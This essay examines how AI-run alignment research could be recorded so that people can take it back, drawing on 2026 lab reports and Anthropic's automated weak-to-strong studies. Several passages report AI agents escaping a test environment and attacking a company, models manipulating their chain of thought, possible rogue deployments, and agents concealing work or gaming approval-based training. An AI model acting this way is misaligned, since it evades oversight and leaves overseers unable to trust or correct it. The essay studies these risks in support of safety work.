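# Keeping AI-produced alignment research readable enough for people to resume it

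## Handing alignment research to AI and taking it back

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. Some of it is ordinary machine learning, in which researchers train a model, measure its behaviour and try to change it, and some is closer to philosophy. During 2026 the leading AI laboratories passed a growing share of their research to AI agents, programs that use a language model to write code, run it and act on the results, often for hours at a time. An agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR).

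A laboratory might later stop trusting its AARs. People would then have to continue research they had not done themselves, relying on whatever the agents had left behind. For this reason, some have proposed that AARs record their methods, reasoning and know-how as they work, in a form people can learn from.

### What alignment researchers do, and how much of it AI does

One empirical problem in alignment research is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It is a proxy for a problem people may face if they have to supervise systems more capable than they are. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, explains how researchers score an attempt. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap between them that it recovers.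 People chose the problem and the scoring rule, but Anthropic's agents designed every experiment and recovered 97% of the gap.

Conceptual work has no such score. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of clarifying the edge cases of corrigibility. A corrigible AI accepts correction from the people responsible for it. Someone has to work out what corrigibility requires when two of those people give contradictory orders, or when an order would make later correction impossible. The only way to test an answer is to check whether the argument for it holds up.

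The laboratories' figures on automation cover AI research in general, so the share for alignment could be higher or lower. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as three days of research output, which overstates it, because an agent can run all day without producing anything useful.

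Success rates are more informative. In a second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents finished delegated tasks with no human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) pointed out that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

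In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and messages, sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, and had Claude rate how far AI carried out each kind. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Because Claude supplied the ratings, the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the increase is probably too large to be an artefact of the grading.

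People still choose the direction of research. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop, distinguishes engineering tasks, such as writing experiment code and fixing bugs, from scientific ones, such as forming hypotheses and interpreting unexpected results. When the workshop was held in July 2025, AI helped most with the engineering.

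That division is becoming less clear. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This matters to anyone who hopes to resume the work, because a person who thought of an experiment still remembers why it seemed worth running, even if an agent ran it. When the agent also had the idea, the only record of the reasons is what it wrote down.

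### Deference and withdrawal

Deference means relying on an AI's research or judgment without being able to check all of it. Redwood Research treats it as a matter of degree. Under full deference, a laboratory trusts its AIs with everything, including strategy and the design of their successors, and would be in serious trouble if they turned out to be badly misaligned. Under partial deference, it might keep some weak safeguards and let AIs handle some areas that are hard to check, while people keep doing the relevant work in others. A laboratory can also defer task by task, trusting an AI completely on some tasks and keeping controls on the rest. Redwood expects this to happen well before full deference, and it seems to best describe what the laboratories were doing in late 2026.

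*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a discussion draft from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead distinguishes handing off trust, where the AIs could do great harm if they chose to, from handing off decisions, where people approve whatever the AIs recommend. One commenter found the idea of handing off trust imprecise, because employees could wreck their company if they all decided to, yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders had handed them trust. Another raised the case of a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on an AI's briefings. Similarly, the head of a laboratory may choose every project and still be deferring to AARs, if the choices rest on results that the AARs produced and summarised.

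Withdrawal is the decision to stop relying on AI agents for research and return the work to people. The most obvious reason to withdraw would be evidence that the agents had misbehaved, and some emerged in 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, as Kahn recounts, after which OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. The evaluation group METR examined the most capable internal models at four companies and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

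A laboratory could also stop trusting its AI agents because it loses the means to test them. Laboratories look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that this method was becoming steadily less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate what they write there, and they sometimes complete complex tasks without writing out any reasoning. A laboratory that can no longer test its agents might take the research back without having caught them misbehaving.

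People might also take alignment research back from AIs that haven't behaved badly. The Redwood essay's author, commenting on the AI Futures draft, thought that power-seeking might be a smaller obstacle to good deference than AIs lacking the wisdom for tasks that are very hard to check, or not really trying to do them well. An honest AAR could produce years of shallow conceptual work before anyone noticed. Taking the research back might also be a deliberate policy. Redwood mentions a pause of several decades in which people do the alignment research, an outcome it might be happy with but considers harder to reach.

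A laboratory that loses confidence in one model may turn to another model rather than to people. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. These figures cover the models researchers trained and experimented on, so they are only indirect evidence about who does the research. Still, they suggest that the first response to distrust would be to switch to another AI. Records that people can use matter most when no available AI is trustworthy enough to take over, or when the work in doubt is something no AI does reliably.

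### Checking, reproducing and extending

The research record is everything the work leaves behind, including papers, code, data, logs, failed attempts and stated reasons. Its legibility is how well a suitably trained person can follow it. Toner and colleagues expect automation to reduce legibility, because AI-driven research would probably produce fewer outputs that people can follow and leave less time to review them. The volume of output adds to the problem. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output per month in June 2026 as in November 2025. Even if research on that scale were logged completely, nobody could read the whole log.

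Legibility also depends on what the reader wants to do. Checking a result means deciding whether the evidence supports it. Reproducing it means running the work again and getting the same answer. AI systems are already good at a basic version of this. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near-perfect in fifteen months, according to Anthropic. Extending a result means building on it by adapting the method to a new model, repairing it when it fails or choosing the next experiment. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for software, where good code has to work and also be something another engineer can understand and build on. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though they did not all agree.

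These aims can be far apart. Suppose an AAR sets out to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It trains a model on 10,000 conversations in which a user disputes an answer, and rewards the model for keeping correct answers and giving up incorrect ones. The reward is weighted at 0.3 against the ordinary training objective. On a test set, the share of correct answers that the model abandons under pressure falls from 40% to 12%. The AAR leaves behind its code, the conversations, the test set and a clear two-page description.

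A trained reader can check this result by recounting the test scores, comparing the code with the description and looking for test conversations in the training data. With enough computing power, the reader can also reproduce the 12%. A year later, the laboratory has withdrawn from AI research and has a new model. The reader applies the same recipe, and the new model does not back down even when the user is right.

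The AAR had seen the same stubbornness when it tried a weight of 0.5, and had settled on 0.3. It had also removed a batch of medical conversations that seemed to make things worse. The record omits all of this because it wasn't needed to explain the final result. So the reader cannot tell whether the exact value of 0.3 matters, or whether to suspect the weight or the data, and has to repeat the search from the beginning.

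A table of failed runs, with a sentence explaining each choice, would have supplied most of what is missing, but might not have supplied all of it. The AAR may have dropped the medical conversations in response to a pattern across many training curves that it could act on but not describe.

### Tacit knowledge in people and in AI

Know-how of this kind is tacit knowledge, which its holder uses but has not written down or cannot write down. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how.

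Harry Collins, a sociologist who had studied how physicists learned to build a new laser, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, because they are keeping it secret, assume everyone knows it or fail to notice that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. A cyclist can balance without being able to state the physics, and knowing the equations would not keep a beginner upright. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it only by taking part. Cycling in traffic, for example, also requires a sense of when drivers will give way, which differs from city to city.

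An AAR can have relational tacit knowledge. The failed run at 0.5 is an example, and so is anything that an AAR wrongly assumes its reader knows. A misaligned AAR might also conceal things on purpose. A rule about records can do more to capture relational tacit knowledge than other kinds, since the agent only has to write it down. While a laboratory trusts its AARs, it can ask them why they did something, but after withdrawal it would have reason to doubt their answers.

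An AAR has no body, so the somatic kind does not apply literally. The nearest counterpart is know-how in a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. Anthropic may have tested this kind of know-how when it took 129 moments at which a human researcher had gone off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the person's in 64% of cases. Anthropic chose moments where the person had room to improve, so the figure does not show that Claude has better judgment overall. It does suggest some skill at choosing what to try next, but the models may not be able to explain accurately how they choose. Pachocki's observation that models complete multi-step tasks with no written reasoning also suggests that they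 may have skills they can't explain, although a model that omits its reasoning might still be able to give it on request.

A laboratory can store an exact copy of a model's weights, which it can't do with a cyclist's body, so the know-how would outlast the model's withdrawal. But only the distrusted model could use that know-how, unless researchers learned to extract it by studying the weights directly.

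Collins doubted that anyone knew how to build a machine with collective tacit knowledge, because machines do not take part in human social life. Language models complicate this because they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, and it is unclear how much unwritten knowledge they also learn from it. AARs that work mainly with one another might also develop working habits that people would not pick up, because people would not be taking part in that work.

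The loss of know-how among researchers may be the more pressing worry. Researchers learn much of what they know by asking colleagues for help, and OpenAI reports that this is happening less. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, one stopped holding them, and posts declined in a main internal channel for technical support. Anthropic quoted an employee who described each small favour that now goes to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration". A record written for "a suitably trained person" is useful only if such people exist, and a laboratory that had delegated its experiments for several years might have few people left who had ever debugged one.

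## Arguments for and against requiring readable research

Most proposals for keeping AI-produced research readable aim to help people check it. Fewer would also help people continue it, and most of these are about science in general or how AI might teach people its concepts, so applying them to withdrawal takes some interpretation.

### Who has proposed what

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes Anthropic agents that recovered 97% of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model. The team could still follow the agents' ideas, and understanding and verifying them took far less time than coming up with them would have. The team expected this to change if training rewards agents only for good results, because such a reward doesn't favour ideas that people can verify. To keep the work checkable, it suggested "legibility training",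 which presumably means rewarding agents for work that people can follow as well as for work that succeeds.

The same article also raises the idea of a searchable record of negative results, which is more relevant to continuing the research. Human researchers usually publish what worked and leave out promising ideas that failed, but AARs log every negative result by default. Wen and colleagues pointed out that being able to search these results would save the next researcher from rediscovering the same failures. They also wanted to use the logs to train future AARs, so the next researcher they had in mind may be an AAR rather than a person.

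In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) required their AARs to describe each method in a "mini-paper" before training a model with it. The mini-paper had to be detailed enough for a person to understand the method and potentially verify it or "further iterate on it".

Some safety researchers also want a rule for people, requiring a team to understand the code that AI writes for a safety experiment so that it can check the result before relying on it. The code can pass its automatic tests and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a scoring bug might inflate one method's results and lead the team to abandon a better one.

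*Automation collapse*, an essay on validating alignment research done by AI, gives a more theoretical reason for people to read the work. If people accept an AI-written training method because the models it produces pass a set of tests, they need an argument that the tests would catch an unsafe model. That argument must be as strong as the one they would demand for a method designed by people. Alternatively, they can read the method itself and the AI's explanation of why it works. This relies more on people being able to check the AI's reasoning, which may be hard.

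*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes legibility among its principles for AI agents in general. It counts an agent as auditable if people can reconstruct its actions, and as legible if they can understand those actions and the planning and intermediate reasoning behind them. The legibility principle is meant to let people investigate incidents and hold someone accountable. A developer could satisfy it without leaving anything that helps a researcher choose the next experiment.

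Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposed a more active role for the AI. In agentic interpretability, a model holds a long conversation with a person, tracks what that person knows and misunderstands, and teaches accordingly. In one of their hypothetical examples, researchers could question a model trained on a project's whole history, including its failures, code changes and developers' discussions. The main aim is for people to keep up with models that may know things no person knows. This is closer to continuing an AI's research than to checking it, though Kim and colleagues were thinking mostly about understanding AI models, not about taking over their research.

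Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, come closest to describing the withdrawal of AI. They imagine an oracle that answers any scientific question correctly but never explains its answers. In a world that relied on it, nobody could "carry on if the oracle were withdrawn". They divide understanding into three abilities: explaining a result and its limits, challenging it and rejecting it if necessary, and continuing to exercise research skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system. They call the last ability "capability retention", and a field could lose it even if people could still explain every result.

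A research group at Columbia University already has a rule with this aim. Its *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* requires members to write first drafts without AI and to know their experiments well enough to answer a reasonable first follow-up question without consulting an AI assistant. They may still use agents for coding. The rule is meant to keep skills from atrophying through disuse or never developing at all. It doesn't produce a record of the research for a successor, but it helps ensure that someone will have the skills to understand one.

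### The argument for a requirement

Nobody seems to have set out the argument for requiring AARs to keep records for human successors in full. It needs at least five premises:

1. A laboratory may at some point withdraw from AI research.
2. It would still need alignment research afterwards, and its people would have time to do it.
3. Those people would lose much more time if they had only the results than if they had a good record.
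4. Nobody could produce an equally good record after the withdrawal.
5. Enough people would have the skill to use it.

If all of these hold, a record is worth requiring whenever the time it is expected to save is worth more than the time spent on it.

The easiest premise to accept is that a laboratory might have to withdraw a model, since laboratories reported in 2026 that models had misbehaved and monitoring had weakened. The record also fairly clearly has to exist before the withdrawal, because a laboratory could not rely on a model it distrusts to explain its old work. People could try to reconstruct the reasoning from raw logs, but that would use up the time the record was supposed to save.

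How much time a record saves depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work mainly by whether a number went up, and what he calls normal science by whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, which he says includes philosophy, futurism and some alignment research, people have only the argument to judge, and he thinks they have been much less successful at reaching agreement. Much alignment research is empirical, and he is therefore more optimistic about automating that part.

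The difference between empirical and conceptual research also affects how easily people can resume work. A person who inherits a poorly documented experiment can usually recover the evidence by running it again, though this may take months. Conceptual research consists of its arguments, so people who cannot follow them have no experiment to rerun. Good records are therefore most valuable for conceptual research, where they are also hardest to write. Carlsmith would automate empirical research first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. If laboratories follow that order, the conceptual work that people would most need explained will come later, from more capable systems.

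An older argument about outsourcing supports the premise about skill. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth expects people who outsource alignment research to have the same problem. They would not know what to ask for, could not tell a real expert from a confident impostor, and would often fail to notice that something had gone wrong, so they could not fix it by trying again. In his view, the client's ignorance is the main bottleneck, and making the AI a better expert does little about it. He advises anyone hoping to outsource the research to learn more about alignment themselves, and thinks even partial understanding helps.

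A review posted below the essay objected that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a client can gain something from an expert who knows more. Wen and colleagues' experience supports this, since they understood their agents' ideas much faster than they could have produced them. But their problem had a numerical score, and *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* suggests that the advantage of grading over generating might be small in less clear-cut cases. Its example is a dispute between the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over how suddenly AI capabilities would take off. Both made reasonable points, and in 2021 observers were confused about who was right.

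If Wentworth is even partly correct, people who follow readable research as it appears become better at directing it and at noticing when it goes wrong. Requiring readability could then be worth the effort even in a laboratory that never stops trusting its AARs.

Reading is probably not enough to keep people skilled, though. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that researchers acquire unwritten expertise by doing research, and that if AI did all of it, the world would eventually stop producing human experts. It notes that schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, and proposes that students likewise run experiments and reproduce known results even where a model has already predicted the outcome correctly. A laboratory that wanted people to be able to resume its research would have to fund some practice of this kind as well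 as the records.

### Objections and replies

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on deference, thinks that human intellectual work could quickly become very uncompetitive. AIs no more capable than top human experts might already run over 30 times faster than people. A laboratory that insisted that people understand its research would then fall behind one that didn't, and would come under pressure to drop the rule just as AIs took over the most important work. The records might also never be used, because people would work too slowly to finish the research in the time available.

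Once a laboratory has taken research back from AI, it matters less that people are slower, since they must do the work anyway and what matters is how good their records are. But if competitors keep using AI, those people may still be too slow to affect what happens. Readable records are therefore most useful if the whole field slows down, or if a laboratory takes back one area of research while AIs it still trusts continue the others. They are also more useful before full deference to AI than after it, when a laboratory might not be able to take the research back.

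Delay is a concern even without competitors. Heidari and Mohseni consider a case in which AI could cure a disease years sooner if people did not insist on leading the research. They reply that people can use a treatment before they understand it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. The finding would enter the scientific record labelled "verified but not yet understood", and explaining it would become a priority for later research. They concede that delay would still do some harm, and that in an extreme emergency speed may matter more than understanding.

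This compromise suits medicine better than alignment. A clinical trial can show that a drug works even when nobody knows why. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that researchers cannot safely test whether an advanced AI misbehaves in situations where it could do serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and then judge what it implies about the advanced AI. It is hard to see how anyone could show that an alignment method works without understanding much of the research behind it.

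Bowkis and colleagues also warn that people may become unable to follow the research however well an AI explains it, which may be the most serious difficulty for any readability requirement. In an early stage of automation, people set the targets and decide whether the evidence shows a model to be safe, while agents optimise against existing measures and run tests. In a later stage, agents invent new research paradigms and measures, and increasingly write the safety assessments themselves. These assessments may use concepts and structures unfamiliar to people, whose role would resemble that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Some arguments might depend on heuristics that an AI has learned from patterns across vast amounts of data, and a written record might not capture this tacit knowledge.

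Legibility training could even make things worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If the reward depends on whether people find an explanation clear, an agent may learn to write explanations that seem clear but are of little use. A laboratory could instead reward the agent for what readers can do after reading, such as predict the result of a modified experiment. Polished prose would be less likely to earn that reward, but testing readers would take much more of their time.

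One research direction that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, "compactification", might help. An agent periodically condenses a large body of research into a few new outputs that keep as much of the information as possible. A second agent reads only these outputs and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the score is how accurate its predictions are. Human reviewers would have far less to read. But the score measures how well an AI understands the condensed version, and a person may need explanations that an AI doesn't. Conclusions are also easier to preserve than the failed attempts and reasons that someone extending the work would want.

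A laboratory could forbid methods that its people cannot follow and accept slower progress. Alternatively, it could let the research move beyond what they understand and keep the earlier records. If the agents were later withdrawn, people could continue from the last stage they had understood, though they would lose whatever the agents had discovered since then. Because later research may become incomprehensible, the laboratory has a reason to collect good records early, while people can still learn from them.

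A different problem is that people can't rely on an AI teacher they distrust. Kim and colleagues mostly accept this. Their approach needs a cooperative model, and they say it may not be the right tool if a model is successfully deceiving people. For uses such as auditing, they would prefer methods that inspect a model's internal workings directly. They still see some role for conversation. Researchers could alter parts of a model while asking it to explain what has changed, and a deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what they could observe. That might expose a lie, but it would be a poor way to learn how to do research.

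The better reply is that an AI could teach people while they still trust it, and they would keep what they had learned. In 2025 Kim and colleagues thought that most advanced models did not consistently show severe deception, and saw this as a limited time in which people could catch up. They also recommend asking the model for a summary report at the end of a conversation, which people could check and improve together. People would still have the report after the withdrawal, although it could not answer follow-up questions.

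This works only if the lessons were honest. If a laboratory catches an AI misbehaving, the AI may already have been misaligned when it was teaching the year before, and people would have reason to doubt everything it taught them. They could more safely rely on lessons they had tested. A researcher who has rerun an experiment and watched it fail in the way the AI described no longer has to trust the AI's account. The objection is therefore much weaker for skills people have practised than for explanations they have only read. It is also stronger for conceptual lessons, which often can't be tested.

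### Waiting for people, or filing records and moving on

A readability requirement could work in two ways. In a waiting regime, an AAR stops at certain points until people understand what it has done. In a filing regime, it stores a written record of its work and carries on, whether or not anybody has read it.

The Columbia group's rule resembles a waiting regime, since members must understand an experiment before they present it. The mini-papers belong to a filing regime, because an AAR in that study needed another AI to approve its mini-paper and code before it could train a model, but did not have to wait for a person. Carlsmith describes a middle option, in which people evaluate the research as it comes out and intervene only if they find a problem. The label for findings that are verified but not yet understood also fits a filing regime, but with somebody keeping track of the backlog.

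As AI becomes faster, waiting for people to understand its research forfeits more of its speed advantage. Suppose a project would take people 20 months to carry out and 2 months to understand once it is finished. An AI that works 20 times faster than people completes it in 1 month, so the total with waiting is 3 months. An AI that works 500 times faster needs about a day, but the total is still slightly over 2 months. Greenblatt makes the same general point about the months people would need to prepare for safe deference, arguing that making the AI faster achieves little once human understanding is the slowest step. A laboratory that waits would lose most of the advantage of a faster model and would be tempted to shorten the wait.

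Filing the records avoids the delay but gives up some of the benefits. If nobody reads them until after a withdrawal, people do not get better at directing the research in the meantime or keep their skills in practice. They may also find something essential missing from the records when it is too late to ask for it. A laboratory could guard against this by having people try to continue the work from a few randomly chosen records while the AARs are still available to fill in the gaps. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise in the opposite direction, measuring how well an AI can continue a completed research project from its notes, code and other documents.

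The two regimes have different strengths, so a laboratory might reasonably use both. It could let AARs file records for routine experiments but make them wait when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as before a new method is used to train the next generation of AARs. It might also make them wait on conceptual work, because a gap in an argument is harder to repair later than a gap in the description of an experiment.

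### What a requirement costs

Requiring readable research has drawbacks. It takes time for the agent to write and for people to read, and the research may be delayed. The laboratory also gives up some methods that would have worked but that the agent cannot explain well enough.

An extra hour of documentation by an AAR is likely to cost little. Chen and colleagues report that running the language model costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Wen and colleagues give a higher figure of about $22 an hour, which also includes the computing power for experiments.

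The loss from ruling out unreadable methods is harder to estimate, because nobody sees what an unrestricted agent would have found. Experiments on models trained to give checkable answers have measured a related loss, called the legibility tax. Wen and colleagues also found a hint of such a loss while developing the weak-to-strong agents, which did worse when made to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing than when they could organise their own work. Without the fixed sequence, the agents tended to run a small test of an uncertain idea before committing to a full experiment. The team had not confirmed this at full scale, and a documentation rule is less restrictive than a prescribed workflow. Still, requiring a full explanation before every small test might discourage the quick exploration that made the agents effective.

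The larger cost is reading. The AARs in the August study proposed 1,601 methods, each with its own mini-paper. If a researcher needed half an hour for each one, reading them all would take about 800 hours, or 20 forty-hour weeks, and cost roughly $120,000 at $150 an hour. If the agents had spent a full hour writing each mini-paper, the writing would have cost about $6,400 at the lower price and $35,000 at the higher one.

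Half an hour per mini-paper is a guess, and it would cover only reading. Checking the code or learning to extend the method would take far longer. But nobody has to read everything. Covering the 20 leading methods for each of the ten alignment failures in the study would mean 200 mini-papers, or 100 hours of reading, and a good summary of the rest might show which failed attempts deserve attention. However, choosing what to leave out requires judgment about the research, so if an AAR makes that choice, readers are again deferring to it.

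As a second illustration, suppose that keeping a record takes 0.6 months of research time and would save people 6 months of reconstruction if the laboratory withdrew. The expected saving is 6 × *p* months, where *p* is the probability of withdrawal, so the record is worth keeping only if *p* is above 10%.

The relevant probability is lower than the chance of withdrawal, because the work must also still be useful when people resume it. If a laboratory thinks it has a 20% chance of withdrawing and that half of its records would be out of date by then, the relevant probability is 10%, which is the break-even point. The 6-month saving is also uncertain. A record that captures only half of what people need saves 3 months, which raises the break-even probability to 20%. Any benefit people get from reading the research before a withdrawal lowers the break-even probability.

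A more basic weakness is that the calculation subtracts months of AI research from months of human research as if they were equivalent. Let *v* be the number of months of human research that one month of AI research is worth. Keeping the record then uses the equivalent of 0.6 × *v* human months, and the break-even probability is *v* divided by 10. If AARs do 30 times as much useful work as people in the same period, *v* is 30 and the break-even probability is 300%, so the record would not be worth keeping even if withdrawal were certain. If a laboratory instead values research by its price, *v* is about 0.03, because an agent-hour costs less than 3% as much as a human hour, and a withdrawal probability of 0.3% would be enough to justify the record.

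Neither figure is a good general estimate. Agents that think 30 times faster do not necessarily make progress 30 times faster, because the training runs they start take just as long. Their work may also be worth little in the cases where the laboratory has to withdraw them, since it would then have reason to doubt their earlier results. And a month of human work saved after a withdrawal could be worth more than an ordinary month if the laboratory is trying to understand a dangerous system at the time.

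The better comparison depends partly on whether AARs have to wait for people. If they do, the laboratory loses calendar time that it cannot recover by running more agents, so the comparison by speed is more relevant. If they can file records and move on, the laboratory can run additional agents to do the writing, so the comparison by price is more accurate. A laboratory that thinks withdrawal unlikely could therefore still justify requiring AARs to file records, but would find it much harder to justify making all of them wait.

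## Written records in Anthropic's automated research runs

Anthropic published two studies of AARs in 2026, and both required the agents to file written records. The agents in the April study wrote mainly for one another, while those in the August study also had to write for human readers.

### Nine agents and a single score

The April agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem described earlier, with a weak model labelling the training data for a stronger one. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered (PGR):

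PGR = (*m* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *c* is the strong model's ceiling accuracy, from training on correct answers, and *m* is the strong model's accuracy with the method. If *w* is 60% and *c* is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The two models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. They were small enough that a training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

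The comparison probably makes the agents look better than they are. The two people were tuning known methods, while the agents could submit answers for scoring without limit and keep methods that scored well by chance. Testing the methods on other tasks is a stricter check. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a news article about the study, the best method reached 0.94 when the models judged mathematical answers and 0.47 when they judged code. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

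People contributed little to the ideas beyond giving each agent a deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers. The agents therefore did most of the reasoning behind the methods, and people could learn that reasoning only from what the agents had written.

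### What the April agents left behind

Each agent had its own isolated workspace and could post findings to a shared forum and store snapshots of its code. Wen and colleagues kept the forum and the snapshots outside the workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident. The logs of failed attempts include even individual training settings that did not work.

A log of failures is more useful if it shows why each method failed. Wen and colleagues contrast their agents with evolutionary search, which keeps and varies ideas based only on their scores. If an idea scores badly because its training became unstable, evolutionary search may abandon the whole approach. An agent can read the training logs, find the instability, change a setting and try again. A person who inherits only a list of failed methods and their scores has no more information than evolutionary search uses, and might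 rule out an approach that only needed smaller training steps.

How readers access the records also seems to matter. During development, Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings among the agents: a keyword search, a more flexible search tool on a remote server, and a complete copy of all findings in each agent's workspace. The complete copy worked best. Agents tended to type keywords into either search tool, whereas browsing turned up findings they would not have known to look for. Someone taking over unfamiliar research also doesn't know what to look for, so a search-only archive may serve them badly. But a person browses hundreds of posts far more slowly than an agent, so a human successor would also need a guide to the important ones.

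The team remarked that the agents' ideas were much quicker to understand than to propose. This is encouraging, but it is an impression, since nobody timed the reading. The readers had also designed the problem, and two of them had just spent a week on it. A successor who joined the project after a withdrawal would start with much less knowledge of the problem.

Wen and colleagues describe most of the ideas as intuitive and simple, and a few as "alien". Their example of an alien one is a method called Overlap Density, which had a PGR of 0.75. It discards half of the training examples and trains the strong model on the half whose labels look most useful. To choose them, it combines four signals:

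- whether a simple classifier can predict the weak model's label from the strong model's internal representation of the example
- whether similar examples have the same label
- how many similar examples there are
- whether the weak model was moderately unsure, since very confident labels may reflect a shortcut and very uncertain ones may be noise.

No single part of this method is hard to follow, but the combination seems alien because few people would have thought of it. The published pseudocode, an informal outline of the program, gives a brief reason for each signal but leaves their relative weights as symbols. A reader could check the idea from the outline and reproduce it with the code the team released. To extend it, the reader would also want to know which other signals the agent had tried, and would have to search the logs to find out.

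Agents did worse with fixed workflows than with none in the development runs. They also did much worse when they started from a large pool of specific ideas generated in advance, many of which sounded principled but failed in practice. Wen and colleagues did not validate either finding at full scale.

### Carrying one method over to Claude Sonnet 4

Across both studies, people came closest to continuing an AAR's research when they tried one of the April methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. Anthropic's news article calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report by Wen and colleagues describes it as one of the top-performing ideas, with a PGR of 0.78, which puts it some way behind the best.

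The method tries to identify which of the weak model's labels are wrong. Before any training, it prompts the strong model to choose the better of two replies, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how often the weak model is wrong in different circumstances, such as when the weak model is unsure or the strong model disagrees with it. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the strong model's answers with these error rates into a probability that each label is correct. It trains the strong model on these probabilities, then uses the newly trained model to re-estimate the weak model's error rates. This cycle runs twice.

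Suppose the weak model labels reply A as better, and its labels are right 70% of the time in cases like this one. If the untrained strong model gives A only a 10% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 21%, and the method overrules the weak label. If the strong model instead gives A a 48% chance, the combined probability is about 68%, and the weak label stands. The method can therefore correct the weak model's mistakes only where the strong model's probability is already fairly far from 50%.

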